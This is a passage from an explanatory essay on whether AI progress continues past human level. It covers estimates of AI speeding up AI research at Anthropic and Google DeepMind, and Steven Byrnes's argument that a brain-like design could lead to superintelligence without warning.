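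Progress has therefore not slowed as models reached and passed human level on many tasks. This and AI proofs of results that no person had proved are evidence against the prediction that progress slows once models match the best human work. A defender of the reflection view can reply that models without reasoning training have improved more slowly, as the view predicts for copying alone. But developers also moved their effort to reasoning models, so comparing the two rates isn't a fair test of the methods. The index also has no score for people, so it can't show when models passed them.

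The same record fits both the independent-route view and the convergence view, since both allow progress to continue past human level. The prediction about text is also hard to test, because developers don't publish enough about their latest training data to show how much of the recent progress came from new human writing.

Progress may also be faster because AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the previous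 pace, with a 95% confidence range of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

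In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's role in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The reports may not conflict, since they cover different companies and use different measures, and the situation may have changed between October and November.

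AI could speed up research by working as people do, in many fast copies, or by working in ways people don't, so a faster pace is not evidence for any of the three views. Whether models think like people matters more for predicting what could limit the speed-up. Suppose AI does 80% of a 100-day project ten times as fast, but people still do the rest. The project would take 28 days, and it would still take 20 if AI did its share instantly. If models have gaps in unexpected places, a single gap could limit the whole process, and a forecaster who looked only at average scores would miss it.

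METR so far sees no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, less than a year away. But METR's estimate concerns well-defined tasks, and much of research is deciding what is worth doing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

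### Would a more brain-like design go further?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks that trends in LLMs are a poor guide to when AI will far surpass people. In his account, LLMs owe most of their ability to imitation. If people write a certain thing in a certain context in the pretraining data, the model learns to write it in that context too. A person who hears a friend say something odd may learn to expect it from that friend, and may decide that the friend is confused, but doesn't start saying it herself.

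Byrnes thinks that learning to predict people is useful, but that automatically doing what they do would get in the way of understanding. He expects a later kind of AI to learn more as the brain does, without relying on imitation as LLMs do. Once such a design could do impressive things that LLMs can't, he expects it to need little further research to become superintelligent. People would then see no warning signs in the LLM trend, because the date of superintelligence would depend on when someone found the new design.

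Critics reply that people also learn by imitation, and that human examples help any learner that can use them. If the new design also learned from human data, it would probably pass through the human range more gradually than Byrnes expects. Chess and Go programs took years to pass through it. Training on computer code also improves LLMs at other tasks, so they do more than repeat what they saw in the same context. The brain's learning methods may be much more complicated than those of LLMs, which would make a sudden breakthrough less likely.

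Byrnes compares today's LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played well but not as well as the best people. His critics point out that even if the analogy holds, LLMs could do a large share of human work before anything replaces them. The discoveries of 2026 weaken the analogy further, because LLMs have now solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. He could answer that reinforcement learning found new combinations of steps the models had imitated, as it did in the letter-rewriting experiment, and that such combinations will eventually run out.

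Progress on tasks with few human examples and no automatic way to check the answer would test his position better than more proofs would. If LLMs improved on those tasks as fast as they have in mathematics, neither imitation nor rewards for checkable answers could easily explain it, which would weaken the case that only a different design could go much further.
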